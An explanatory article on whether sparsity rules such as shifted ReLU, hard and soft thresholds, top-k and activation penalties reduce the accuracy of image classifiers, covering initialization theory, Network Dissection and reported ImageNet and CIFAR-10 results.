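# Whether sparse, thresholded activations make image classifiers less accurate

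## What sparse, thresholded activations are and why they might be easier to interpret

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "airliner" or "ski resort". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass a picture's pixels through a series of layers to produce a score for each category. Each layer turns one set of numbers into another, and the numbers between the pixels and the scores are called activations. In a standard network, many activations are nonzero for any given picture, and it is hard to tell what each one represents. Some researchers therefore build or retrain networks with a rule that sets the smaller activations to zero, hoping that people can identify what the remaining ones represent. It is an open question whether this rule makes the networks less accurate.

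According to the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), convolutional networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, and another design, the transformer, has taken over since 2021. Convolutional networks are still convenient for studying interpretability because their internal activations form maps that researchers can lay over the image and inspect.

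### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional layer contains filters, which are small grids of numbers (weights) that the network learns in training. The layer slides each filter across the image. At every position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. For a greyscale image $I$ and a filter $K$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the activation in row $r$ and column $s$ of the output is

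$$A_{r,s}=\sum_{p=1}^{m}\sum_{q=1}^{n} K_{p,q}\;I_{r+p-1,\;s+q-1}.$$

*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) illustrates this with a 3×3 image and a 2×2 filter, which give a 2×2 output. Suppose every row of the image is 0, 0, 1 (dark, dark, bright) and every row of the filter is −1, 1. The sum is 0 over the left part of the image and 2 over the right part, so this filter detects places where dark changes to bright.

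Colour images have three values per pixel, so filters need depth as well. A 5×5 filter on a colour image has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights, plus a bias, which is a constant that the layer adds to the sum (Stanford CS231n course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks*). On a 32×32 image the filter fits in 28×28 positions, so it produces a 28×28 map of activations. Six filters produce six maps. A filter together with its map is called a channel. Feucht and Bau (2024) note in *Neuron Interpretation* that some researchers call the whole channel a "neuron", while others use that word only for a single position in the map. Researchers who ask what a "unit" of a convolutional layer means are usually asking about the channel.

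After the convolution, a function replaces negative numbers with zero, and a pooling step often shrinks the maps. The next layer takes these maps as input. First-layer filters tend to respond to oriented edges and contrasting colours, while filters in deeper layers tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

The step from the last maps to the class scores matters most for interpretation. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, describe a common arrangement. The network first adds up (or averages) each channel's map $f_k(x,y)$ into one number, $F_k=\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$. The score of category $c$ is then a weighted sum over channels, and a final formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

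$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c F_k, \qquad P_c=\frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(S_{c'})}.$$

Each channel contributes exactly $w_k^c F_k$ to the score. If channel 12 responded only to snow, we could say how much the snow in a picture counted towards "ski resort". But when hundreds of channels are nonzero and most have no obvious meaning, knowing their contributions explains very little.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the highest-scoring category is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct category is among the five highest-scoring. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains why the contest allowed five guesses. With more than a million images, the organisers could label only one object in each, so a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and "apple" would hardly be a wrong answer. The accuracy drop from sparsity is the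 accuracy of the standard network (the same architecture without any added sparsity) minus that of the sparse one, in percentage points. For example, a fall from 76% to 74% is a drop of 2 points.

The experiments repeatedly use three image collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in 10 categories, with 10,000 of them for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The version of ImageNet used in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) has 1.2 million images of objects in 1,000 categories. Places365 has 1.6 million images of scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, in 365 categories. Random guessing is correct 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, 0.1% on ImageNet and 0.27% on Places365. A rule may well reduce accuracy with a thousand categories even if it doesn't with ten, because the network has many more distinctions to draw.

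### Five rules that set activations to zero

The usual function after a convolution is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x).$$

Activation sparsity is the share of activations that are exactly zero, averaged over images. ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, already produces many zeros. If its inputs were random and centred on zero, about half its outputs would be zero. In *Inducing and Exploiting Activation Sparsity for Fast Neural Network Inference*, Kurtz, Kopinsky and colleagues (2020) measured 53% sparsity in ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier. Any rule added to increase sparsity in such a network starts from about half, so a reported "60% sparsity" is a smaller change than it sounds.

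The other rules push the share higher. Two of them come from Price, Daultry Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations*. The shifted ReLU subtracts a threshold τ before it cuts:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}_\tau(x)=\max(0,\,x-\tau).$$

Soft thresholding treats positive and negative numbers alike. It returns 0 when $|x|\le\tau$ and otherwise moves $x$ towards zero by τ:

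$$\mathrm{ST}_\tau(x)=x-\mathrm{sign}(x)\,\tau \quad\text{when } |x|>\tau.$$

The hard threshold, which Kurtz and colleagues named FATReLU, leaves the survivors at full size:

$$\mathrm{FATReLU}_\tau(x)=x \ \text{ if } x\ge\tau,\ \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

Top-k has no fixed threshold at all. It keeps the k largest activations of a layer or channel and sets the rest to zero. Here are all five on the list −2.0, −0.3, 0.2, 0.9, 1.5, 3.0, with τ = 1 and k = 3:

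| Rule | Output | Zeros out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.9, 1.5, 3.0 | 2 |
| Shifted ReLU | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 2.0 | 4 |
| Hard threshold | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.5, 3.0 | 4 |
| Soft thresholding | −1.0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 2.0 | 3 |
| Top-k | 0, 0, 0, 0.9, 1.5, 3.0 | 3 |

The shifted ReLU and the hard threshold silence the same activations and differ only in what they do to the others. The shifted version shrinks every survivor by τ, and is the same thing as an ordinary ReLU with τ taken off the bias. The hard version has a jump in it: with τ = 1, an input of 0.99 gives 0 and an input of 1.00 gives 1.00. No change of bias can imitate that, and Kurtz and colleagues found the jump awkward enough for training from scratch that they applied the function to networks after training. (The continuous rules have training troubles of their own in deep networks.)

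How much sparsity a given τ produces depends on the spread of the inputs. Price and colleagues calculate it for normally distributed inputs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of 1, the shifted ReLU returns zero 84% of the time, but soft thresholding does so only 68% of the time because it also lets large negative numbers through. To reach 85%, the shifted ReLU needs τ ≈ 1.04 and soft thresholding needs τ ≈ 1.44. Two networks with the same τ can therefore have very different sparsity, so comparisons should match them on the share of zeros.

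Top-k fixes that share in advance, so it keeps weak activations when there are too few strong ones, whereas a threshold lets the number of active units vary with the picture. Suppose a fainter picture halves every number in the list, to −1.0, −0.15, 0.1, 0.45, 0.75, 1.5. The hard threshold now keeps one number instead of two, while top-k still keeps three, the smallest of them only 0.45.

In *Adaptive Activation Thresholding*, Sun, Ravi and Singh apply the top-k idea separately for each category. At the last layer, they keep only the K largest products of weight and activation, $W_i^cX_i$, for each category $c$. An activation can then count towards "TV" but be left out of the sum for "canal" in the same picture.

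### Which kind of sparsity

*Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) distinguishes activation sparsity, where few neurons are active at any time, from weight sparsity, where each neuron has few connections. A network can have sparse activations without sparse weights. In a toy layer from Feucht and Bau, all nine weights are nonzero, yet the input (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) gives ReLU outputs of 0.67, 1.57 and 0. For the input (0.6, 0, 0), two of the three outputs are zero. The number of zero activations thus depends on the input, whereas a pruned weight is absent for every image. Many studies show that networks still perform well after heavy pruning of their weights, but this does not establish that they would do so after equally heavy cuts to their activations.

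Neuroscientists distinguish two kinds of activation sparsity. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) defines population sparsity as few neurons firing at a given moment, and lifetime sparsity as each neuron firing rarely over time. In a classifier, population sparsity means that few units are active for a given image, and lifetime sparsity means that each unit is active for few images. The same survey describes a 2018 measurement that found both in the visual cortex of macaques. About 0.5% of neurons responded to any given natural picture, and each neuron responded strongly to fewer than 0.5% of pictures.

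A network can have sparse activations without having units that are easy to interpret. For example, suppose two networks each have ten units and process the same ten images. In the first, each unit is active for a different image. In the second, one unit is active for all ten images and the other nine are never active. Both networks have 90% activation sparsity, because only one unit is active for each image. But in the second network, an observer can't learn anything about an image from the unit that is always active, and the other nine have no activity to interpret.

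Real networks show a milder form of this. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compared sparsity across images with sparsity across units in the last three layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, two early ImageNet classifiers. It used 674 units per layer and roughly the same 806 images that earlier researchers had used to study brain cells. In each layer, sparsity was higher across images than across units. A minority of very rarely active units accounted for much of the networks' sparsity. The remaining units were active more often than the average would suggest, so a layer's average can hide the units that are hardest to interpret.

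### Why sparse units should be easier to name

The case for sparsity has two parts, and they rest on different sides of the distinction just drawn.

A decision may be easier to interpret when fewer units contribute to it. Sun and colleagues give a toy example with three units, for screens, remote controls and keyboards, and two categories, TV and laptop. A standard network might score "laptop" as 1.4 × keyboard − 0.2 × screen − 0.2 × remote control. The negative weight on "screen" is confusing because laptops have screens. It arises because training pushes the weights of competing categories apart. Under a rule that allows only a few units per category, the score might become 0.5 × keyboard + 0.5 × screen, which is easier to follow. The example assumes that each unit already has a clear meaning, without which using fewer units would not make the decision intelligible. Sun and colleagues acknowledge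 that using fewer features helps if the features are good, and that in practice the network has to learn its features at the same time.

Thresholding can make a unit easier to interpret by removing its weaker responses. Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, while a monosemantic unit responds to only one. If a unit's activation is about 3.0 for dogs and 0.4 for car wheels, a threshold of 1 removes the response to wheels and leaves a unit that a person could fairly call a dog detector. This works only when the secondary responses are weak. If the activation is 3.0 for dogs and 2.8 for wheels, no threshold can remove the response to wheels and leave the unit useful. The network would have to learn to divide features among its units differently before this unit had one meaning.

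It is unclear whether limiting the number of active units per image makes each unit represent a single thing. The limit may discourage units that respond to several things, because each takes up one of the few active places while leaving it unclear which thing is present. But dogs and car wheels seldom matter in the same picture, so one unit can represent both with little risk of confusion, and the limit gives no direct reason to separate them. Only measurement can show which effect is stronger in training.

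### Network Dissection

The most common measurement is Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017. It scores a channel by how well the image regions that activate it overlap with regions that people have labelled with a concept. To supply these labels, the team assembled Broden, a set of images labelled for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel.

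For each channel $k$ the method collects the activations over all positions in all images and finds the value $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed. It enlarges the channel's map to the size of the picture and marks every position at or above $T_k$. This gives a mask $M_k$, which it compares with the labelled region $L_c$ of each concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU, summed over the images:

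$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum |M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k\cup L_c|}.$$

If a channel marks 200 pixels, the dogs in the images cover 300 and the two regions share 100, their union is 400 pixels and the IoU is 100/400, or 0.25. Each channel is labeled with its highest-scoring concept, and counts as a detector for that concept if the score exceeds 0.04. A layer's interpretability is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector. The cutoff is low, since two regions of equal size can reach it by sharing less than 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even so, only a small fraction of units in the most interpretable network passed it, and also questions whether a match reveals what a unit does.

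A channel with a low score can still be a useful detector. Using a later version of the method, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found a channel in a scene-classification network with an IoU of 9% for airplanes. A cut-off on the channel's peak activation separated ImageNet's two airplane categories from the other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on airplanes and on everything else). This version marks the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%, and takes its concept regions from a segmentation program instead of human labels, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from 2017.

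Thresholding a layer of a finished network cannot by itself make that layer look more interpretable under Network Dissection, because the method uses only each channel's very highest activations. If a hard threshold sets the lowest 80% of each channel's activations to zero, the top 0.5% stay the same, so the masks and the score hardly change. A higher score has to come from training that changes what the channels respond to.

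### Two expectations about accuracy

Bau, Zhou and colleagues also showed that a network can lose this kind of interpretability without losing accuracy. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a blend of all the old ones. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, but accuracy did not change, because the next layer can undo the rotation exactly. It is harder to tell whether thresholding can make a network more interpretable without reducing its accuracy, because a threshold, unlike a rotation, cannot be undone.

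Pessimists expect thresholding to reduce accuracy because it discards information. Once a rule has replaced 0.2 and 0.9 with zero, later layers receive the same value for both. A network that keeps all its activations could also apply the threshold if that helped, so the best possible classifier under the constraint cannot be more accurate than the best possible one without it. Sun and colleagues hope for a better outcome but acknowledge that networks trained as a whole under sparsity constraints often lose measurable accuracy.

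The argument is sound, but it applies to the best possible classifier, which training does not find. It also does not establish whether the lost information was useful. There are more than $10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 active units out of 512, even ignoring how strongly each is active, and it is not obvious that distinguishing a thousand categories requires more than that.

Optimists expect most activations to be redundant, so making them sparse should not reduce accuracy, up to a point. Kurtz and colleagues found that many activations in trained networks cluster near zero, and that removing the smallest ones sometimes improved accuracy slightly, perhaps because they carried mostly noise. They also found a larger share of zeros in wider networks (58% in a double-width ResNet-50, against 53% in the ordinary one), which fits the idea that only a limited set of features is relevant to a given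 picture, however many the network has. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of pruning methods, describes the typical curve as "Occam's hill", in which accuracy rises a little as sparsity increases, stays level over a long stretch, then drops quickly.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues took a network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene and silenced channels in its last convolutional layer, which has 512. When they left only the 20 channels most important for "ski resort", the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes with 77.7% accuracy, against 81.4% with all 512 (chance is 50%). The other 492 channels added little for that category, but accuracy over all 365 categories fell from 53.3% to 2.1% without them, since other scenes depend on other channels. The experiment silenced the same channels for every picture, which is much more restrictive than a threshold or top-k,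 where each picture can activate its own 20.

Under both expectations, accuracy must collapse when almost no units are left active. They differ on whether accuracy declines from the first added zero or holds steady for a while before falling. Even if it holds steady at first, sparsity would improve interpretability without reducing accuracy only if the units became easier to name before the decline began.

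## Theory of training deep networks with thresholded activations

A sparse network can be inaccurate because its zeros removed useful information or because its training failed. Price and colleagues showed in 2024 that very deep networks with a shifted ReLU or soft thresholding are prone to training failure. The problem is already present in the random initial weights, and capping large activations mostly fixes it.

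### How signals pass through a random network

Price and colleagues draw each starting weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where N is the number of inputs to the layer, and each bias from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_b^2$. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and its bias to get a number h, the pre-activation, and then applies a rule φ such as ReLU. Because h is a sum of many random terms, in a wide layer it is close to normally distributed with mean 0. A single number, the variance q of the pre-activations, therefore describes the layer, and it determines the variance of the next one:

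$$q_{\text{next}}=V(q)=\sigma_w^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\varphi(\sqrt{q}\,Z)^2\right]+\sigma_b^2,$$

where Z is a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The function V is the variance map. If some value q* satisfies V(q*) = q*, a layer with that variance passes it on unchanged, and q* is a fixed point. It is stable when the slope V′(q*) is below 1. With a slope of 0.7, for example, a 10% deviation from q* shrinks to 7% in the next layer and to about 3.4% after three layers. With a slope above 1 the deviation grows.

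Stable variance is not enough for training. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the network's error would respond to a small change in that weight. The procedure works backwards from the last layer to the first, and each layer multiplies the mean square of the gradients by

$$\chi=\sigma_w^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\varphi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,Z)^2\right],$$

where φ′ is the slope of the rule. If χ is 1.1, the mean square grows 117-fold over 50 layers, and the weights change wildly. If χ is 0.9, it shrinks to 0.5% of its original size, and the early layers hardly learn. The same number governs what happens to two slightly different images. Above 1, the network drives their activations apart, and below 1 it pulls them together until the later layers can barely distinguish them. Researchers call the boundary, χ = 1, the edge of chaos, and very deep networks without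 special aids generally have to start there. To put a network on it, one chooses $\sigma_w^2$ to make χ equal 1 and then $\sigma_b^2$ to make q* a fixed point.

### Why a positive threshold makes the variance run away

The shifted ReLU has a slope of 1 above its threshold τ and 0 below it, so its average squared slope is the share of active units, 1 − s, where s is the sparsity. For χ to equal 1, $\sigma_w^2$ has to be 1/(1 − s), which is 2 at 50% sparsity, 3.3 at 70% and 6.7 at 85%. The weights have to be larger at higher sparsity because fewer units pass the gradient back.

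The threshold follows from the sparsity one wants:

$$\tau=\sqrt{q^*}\;\Phi^{-1}(s),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(s)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability s. At q* = 1 this gives τ ≈ 0.25 for 60% sparsity, 0.52 for 70%, 0.84 for 80% and 1.04 for 85%.

For this rule, however, the slope of the variance map at q* is also $\sigma_w^2(1-s)$, which equals χ. A network on the edge of chaos therefore has V′(q*) = 1, on the border between stable and unstable variance. Lowering the slope would also lower χ, and the gradients would vanish. A standard ReLU network is on the same border, but its variance map is a straight line, so any drift in variance passes unchanged from layer to layer. With a positive threshold the map curves upwards, so variance that drifts above q* keeps growing.

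At 70% sparsity, with τ = 0.52 and q* = 1, the formula maps a variance of 0.5 in one layer to 0.55 in the next, which is closer to 1. But it maps a variance of 2 to 2.11, which is further from 1, and at 85% sparsity it maps 2 to 2.31. The cause is a feedback loop. The threshold is fixed, so when the pre-activations spread out, more units exceed it, and the extra signal spreads the next layer's pre-activations even further.

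In a network of finite width, the variance fluctuates randomly around q*, and in a deep network it is likely to exceed q* in some layer. This also makes the gradients unstable. At a variance of 2 in the 70% network, χ is about 1.18, and the mean square of the gradients would grow nearly 5,000-fold over 50 layers even if the variance stayed at 2.

Soft thresholding has the same defect more severely because it needs a higher threshold to reach the same sparsity. At 70% sparsity, the curvature of its variance map at q* is 0.81, compared with 0.30 for the shifted ReLU.

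### Clipping large activations

Price and colleagues' remedy is to put a ceiling m on the output:

$$\mathrm{CReLU}_{\tau,m}(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x<\tau\\ x-\tau & \tau\le x\le \tau+m\\ m & x>\tau+m.\end{cases}$$

With τ = 1 and m = 1, an input of 1.5 still gives 0.5, but an input of 3.0 gives 1.0 instead of 2.0. The ceiling weakens the feedback loop, since a unit that has reached it adds nothing more to the next layer however large its input becomes. In the mathematics, it separates the two quantities that had coincided:

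$$V'(q^*)=\chi-\sigma_w^2\,c\;g(t+c),\qquad t=\tau/\sqrt{q^*},\quad c=m/\sqrt{q^*}.$$

Here t and c are the threshold and the ceiling, measured in standard deviations of the pre-activations, and g is the standard normal density.

The subtracted term is positive for any finite ceiling, so a network can have both χ = 1 and a slope below 1. Price and colleagues tried ceilings that gave slopes of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At 85% sparsity, these ceilings are m = 0.81, 1.17 and 1.74.

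A low ceiling reduces expressivity, the range of functions that a network can represent. Units at the ceiling all output the same number, however far their inputs exceed it, and they pass no gradient back. For normally distributed inputs at 85% sparsity, about 22% of the active units are at the ceiling when m = 0.81, 9% when m = 1.17 and 2% when m = 1.74. Raising the ceiling lets units distinguish more of these inputs, but the variance map V then curves upward again. It may stay close to the line V(q) = q over a wide range of q, or cross it again at a larger variance, where χ exceeds 1 and the gradients explode.

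Price and colleagues saw both problems in fully connected networks of 100 layers, which they trained five times per setting on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The standard ReLU network reached 94% accuracy. At 85% sparsity, average accuracy was also 94% with the middle ceiling, but 78% with the low one and 28% with the high one. With the high ceiling, training failed in four of the five runs. In one of these, the gradients reached about a thousand in the first training step and a million by the third. The low ceiling caused a different failure. The gradients started at a normal size, but training was slow, and the error later jumped and did not fully come back down. The theory does not predict this failure, and Price and colleagues do not explain it.

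Clipping would also complicate Network Dissection, which marks the top 0.5% of a channel's activations. With m = 1.17 at 85% sparsity, about 1.4% of all activations equal the maximum value at initialization, so the method could not pick out the strongest responses among them. Training may change that share, so anyone scoring a clipped network would have to measure it after training.

### Results on CIFAR-10

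The convolutional networks in the 2024 experiments had 50 layers of 300 channels each. Price and colleagues trained each one for 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images. The standard ReLU network reached 70% accuracy. With an unclipped shifted ReLU, accuracy was 68% at 60% sparsity but fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, at 70% sparsity. (According to the paper's text, the drop came at 60% sparsity, but the table of results lists 68% accuracy there.) With unclipped soft thresholding, accuracy was already down to 10% at 50% sparsity.

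Clipping the activations largely prevented these failures. At 70% sparsity, the clipped shifted ReLU reached 68 to 70% accuracy, depending on the ceiling, and at 85% it reached 65 to 66%. The sparsity measured on test images stayed within about 2 points of the target. At 85% sparsity, clipped soft thresholding reached 63% accuracy with the two lower ceilings but 29% with the highest.

On their own, these figures suggest that a network can do without 70% of its activations with almost no loss of accuracy, and without 85% with a drop of 4 or 5 points. But they come from one training run per setting, and a later set of runs is much less encouraging. *How Controlling the Variance can Improve Training Stability of Sparsely Activated DNNs* (Dent and Tanner, 2026) reports the median of four runs per setting, each from a different random start, for the same kind of network. Tanner also co-wrote the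 2024 paper. The ranges below cover the three ceilings, all at q* = 1.

| Rule | Target sparsity | Price and colleagues, single runs | Dent and Tanner, medians of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 70% | 71% |
| Shifted ReLU | 60% | 68% | – |
| Shifted ReLU | 70% | 10% | – |
| Clipped shifted ReLU | 60% | 69–70% | 70–72% |
| Clipped shifted ReLU | 70% | 68–70% | 45–67% |
| Clipped shifted ReLU | 80% | 64–65% | 54–58% |
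| Clipped shifted ReLU | 85% | 65–66% | 49–51% |
| Clipped shifted ReLU | 90% | – | 22–41% |

In the later paper, accuracy drops by 20 to 22 points at 85% sparsity. Luck in the single runs of 2024 probably doesn't explain the difference, because all six of the 2024 results at 80% and 85% sparsity are well above all six of the later medians. A difference in set-up is more likely. The later networks trained for 300 passes instead of 200, with a learning rate (the size of the training steps) that fell gradually and a somewhat different split of the images. The standard network did equally well both times, so whatever changed affected the sparse networks in particular. Both papers found little or no loss of accuracy at 60% sparsity, but the earlier figure of a 4-point drop at 85% is not established.

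### Failed training or missing information

The collapse at 70% sparsity cannot be due to missing information. A clipped layer retains less information than an unclipped one with the same threshold, since it silences the same units and also erases the differences among the strongest. Yet clipping raised accuracy from 10% to almost that of the standard network. Depth points the same way, if less decisively. On MNIST, the unclipped shifted ReLU at 70% sparsity gave 10% in networks of 100 layers but averaged 93% in networks of 30. (A deeper network applies the threshold more often, so it may lose more information as well.)

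The smaller drops are harder to diagnose. Dent and Tanner tried to reduce them by starting from a larger variance, with q* = 2 or 3 instead of 1. At 85% sparsity, raising q* from 1 to 3 increased median accuracy by 1 to 7 points, depending on the ceiling, to 56% at best. But at 80% sparsity with the highest ceiling, the same change lowered the median from 54% to 28%.

They attribute the gains to a variance map with less curvature. But their method also raises τ and m in proportion to √q*. The network at q* = 3 is therefore the network at q* = 1 with its inputs, biases and pre-activations all multiplied by 1.73, and a 10% deviation in the variance behaves the same way in both. A likelier explanation is that larger activations produce larger gradients for the weights, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate. The two networks discard the same information before training and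 can represent the same classifications, so the difference in accuracy must come from training. At least part of the 20-point drop can therefore be avoided while keeping 85% of activations at zero.

A separate branch of theory covers whether thresholding loses information about the input. *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) analyses when a ReLU layer loses none, meaning that no two inputs produce the same output. This depends on the weights, the biases and the range of the inputs. Roughly, for every possible input, the units that remain active must be enough to reconstruct it. *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* (2025) gives the matching condition for layers whose activations have a ceiling, where the units that have not reached the ceiling must be enough to reconstruct the input.

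*The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (2026) illustrates this with two ReLU units, one receiving x and the other −x. Together they preserve x, because subtracting the second output from the first gives x back. If both units have a threshold of 1, both output 0 for every x between −1 and 1, so the layer merges all those values. A ceiling of 1 on each output would also merge all values above 2, and all those below −2.

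By this standard, heavy sparsity loses information. In a fully connected layer with 300 inputs and 300 units, 85% sparsity leaves about 45 units active, far too few to determine 300 arbitrary numbers. But an ordinary ReLU leaves about 150 active, which is also too few, and ReLU networks classify well. A classifier needs to keep only the information that separates the categories, not everything required to reconstruct its input. The injectivity results can't show whether the lost information mattered for classification. An experiment can, but only if the sparse network trained properly.

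That is a reason for caution with the CIFAR-10 figures. An accuracy of 70% is low for CIFAR-10, where good convolutional networks exceed 90%. Price and colleagues say they chose extreme depth to test the theory, not to achieve high absolute accuracy. A network that makes so many errors may not be using the finer distinctions that a threshold removes, so a better network could lose more accuracy at the same sparsity. It could also lose less, if poor training caused most of the measured drop. Neither paper measured interpretability, and the theory makes no prediction about it because it treats the units of a layer as interchangeable random variables.

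### Residual networks

The networks in these experiments also lack skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that signals and gradients can bypass the layer. ResNet-50 and many other image classifiers depend on them. Price and colleagues leave networks with skip connections to future work, and Dent and Tanner exclude them because they argue that a skip connection would undo the sparsity and the saving in computation. Even if 85% of a layer's outputs are zero, adding the layer's mostly nonzero input leaves few zeros in the sum. A researcher interpreting such a network therefore has to decide whether to examine the sparse output or the dense sum that later layers receive.

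Skip connections and batch normalisation give some reason to expect less trouble with training. *Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang and Schoenholz, 2017) applied the same kind of analysis to residual networks with ordinary activation functions. In most cases, skip connections made gradients grow more slowly than exponentially with depth. ReLU was an exception in one of the paper's two designs, but the gradients of the weights still stayed roughly the same size from layer to layer. The model had no convolutions, thresholds or batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each channel's pre-activations to a set variance during training. Batch normalisation should prevent the runaway variance described above from building up across layers, but it does not guarantee stable gradients.

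The collapse at 70% sparsity is therefore a poor guide to how a thresholded ResNet would train, and an equally poor guide to networks thresholded after training. Those networks also have sharp limits in individual layers, but their weights were learned before the threshold was applied.

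## Experiments that threshold a network after it has been trained

Researchers can avoid the failures of training a sparse network from scratch by taking a standard network that already classifies well and making it sparse. The best-known experiments of this kind, from 2018 to 2020, were meant to make classification faster, since a processor can skip any multiplication by zero. In 2020, Kurtz and colleagues found that several ImageNet classifiers lost less than 0.3 points of accuracy with 60% to 84% of their activations at zero. They also found that each layer had a sparsity limit beyond which even substantial retraining did not restore accuracy.

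### The L1 penalty

Georgiadis (2018), in *Accelerating Convolutional Neural Networks via Activation Map Compression*, used no threshold beyond the one in ReLU. He continued the training of finished networks with a penalty on their activations. Ordinary training minimises an error $E_0$. The new quantity to minimise was

$$E=E_0+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{l}\alpha_l\,\lVert x_{l,n}\rVert_1,$$

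where $x_{l,n}$ stands for the activations of layer $l$ on image $n$, N is the number of images in a training step, and $\alpha_l$ sets the strength of the penalty. The L1 norm $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. It pushes every positive activation down with the same force, however large the activation is, so small ones that do little to reduce the error tend to reach zero.

Georgiadis made two sparse versions of each ImageNet network, one tuned to preserve accuracy and one tuned for high sparsity. The table gives top-1 accuracy, with the share of zeros in brackets.

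| Network | Standard | Tuned for accuracy | Tuned for sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.6% (39%) | 69.9% (50%) | 68.6% (66%) |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% (43%) | 74.0% (53%) | 67.7% (70%) |
| Inception-V3 | 75.8% (46%) | 76.1% (66%) | 68.9% (75%) |

The versions in the middle column are 0.2 to 0.7 points more accurate than the standard networks, but sparsity may not be the reason. They had up to 100 extra passes through the training images, whereas the standard networks were downloaded pretrained and not trained further. A fair test would be to give the standard networks the same extra training without the penalty. In the last column, the drop in accuracy ranges from 1 point for ResNet-18 to almost 7 for Inception-V3.

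### The squared Hoyer penalty and hard thresholds

Kurtz and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with the squared Hoyer penalty, which for a list of activations $v$ is

$$H(v)=\frac{\left(\sum_i |v_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

If k activations are equal and the rest are zero, H is exactly k, so the penalty behaves like a smooth count of active units. Four short lists show how it differs from L1:

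| Activations | L1 norm | Squared Hoyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 16/4 = 4 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 4/1 = 4 |
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 16/10 = 1.6 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 16/16 = 1 |

A network can halve its L1 penalty by halving all its activations, without producing a single zero. This leaves the Hoyer penalty unchanged, because that penalty falls only when the activity becomes more concentrated. Differentiating H shows that the penalty pushes activations smaller than $\sum v_i^2/\sum |v_i|$ down and larger ones up. In the third list this ratio is 2.5, so the penalty pushes the 1 towards zero and the 3 upwards, while L1 would shrink both.

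After about ten passes of fine-tuning with this penalty, Kurtz and colleagues measured how sensitive each layer was to a hard threshold. Keeping the weights fixed, they took one layer at a time, set all its activations below the threshold to zero, and recorded the network's error on batches of training images as they raised the threshold. They could then use each layer's error curve to find the highest threshold that kept the loss of accuracy within a chosen tolerance, initially 0.2%.

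They then applied the thresholds to all the layers at once and retrained the network for one pass through the training images. If accuracy recovered, they tried a larger tolerance, and if not, a smaller one, halving the range each time until they found the largest tolerance from which the network could recover. This single tolerance determines the thresholds for the whole network, with lower thresholds in the sensitive layers.

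The resulting activation sparsities on ImageNet were:

| Network | Standard | L1 penalty | Hoyer penalty | Hoyer penalty and thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 48% | 52% | 58% | 60% |
| ResNet-18 | 53% | 55% | 62% | 67% |
| ResNet-50 | 53% | 54% | 61% | 65% |
| Double-width ResNet-50 | 58% | – | – | 81% |
| ResNet-101 | 57% | – | – | 79% |
| Double-width ResNet-101 | 63% | – | – | 84% |

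In ResNet-18 the share of active units fell from 47% to 33%, so the network could do without about 30% of the activations it had been using. The double-width ResNet-101 could do without more than half. The weights had to adapt first, since thresholds without any retraining raised the sparsity of ResNet-18 by less than 3 points. The accuracy comparison has the same weakness as Georgiadis's, because the sparse networks had about 20 more passes of training than the standard ones. The true loss of accuracy may therefore be slightly more than the reported 0.3 points.

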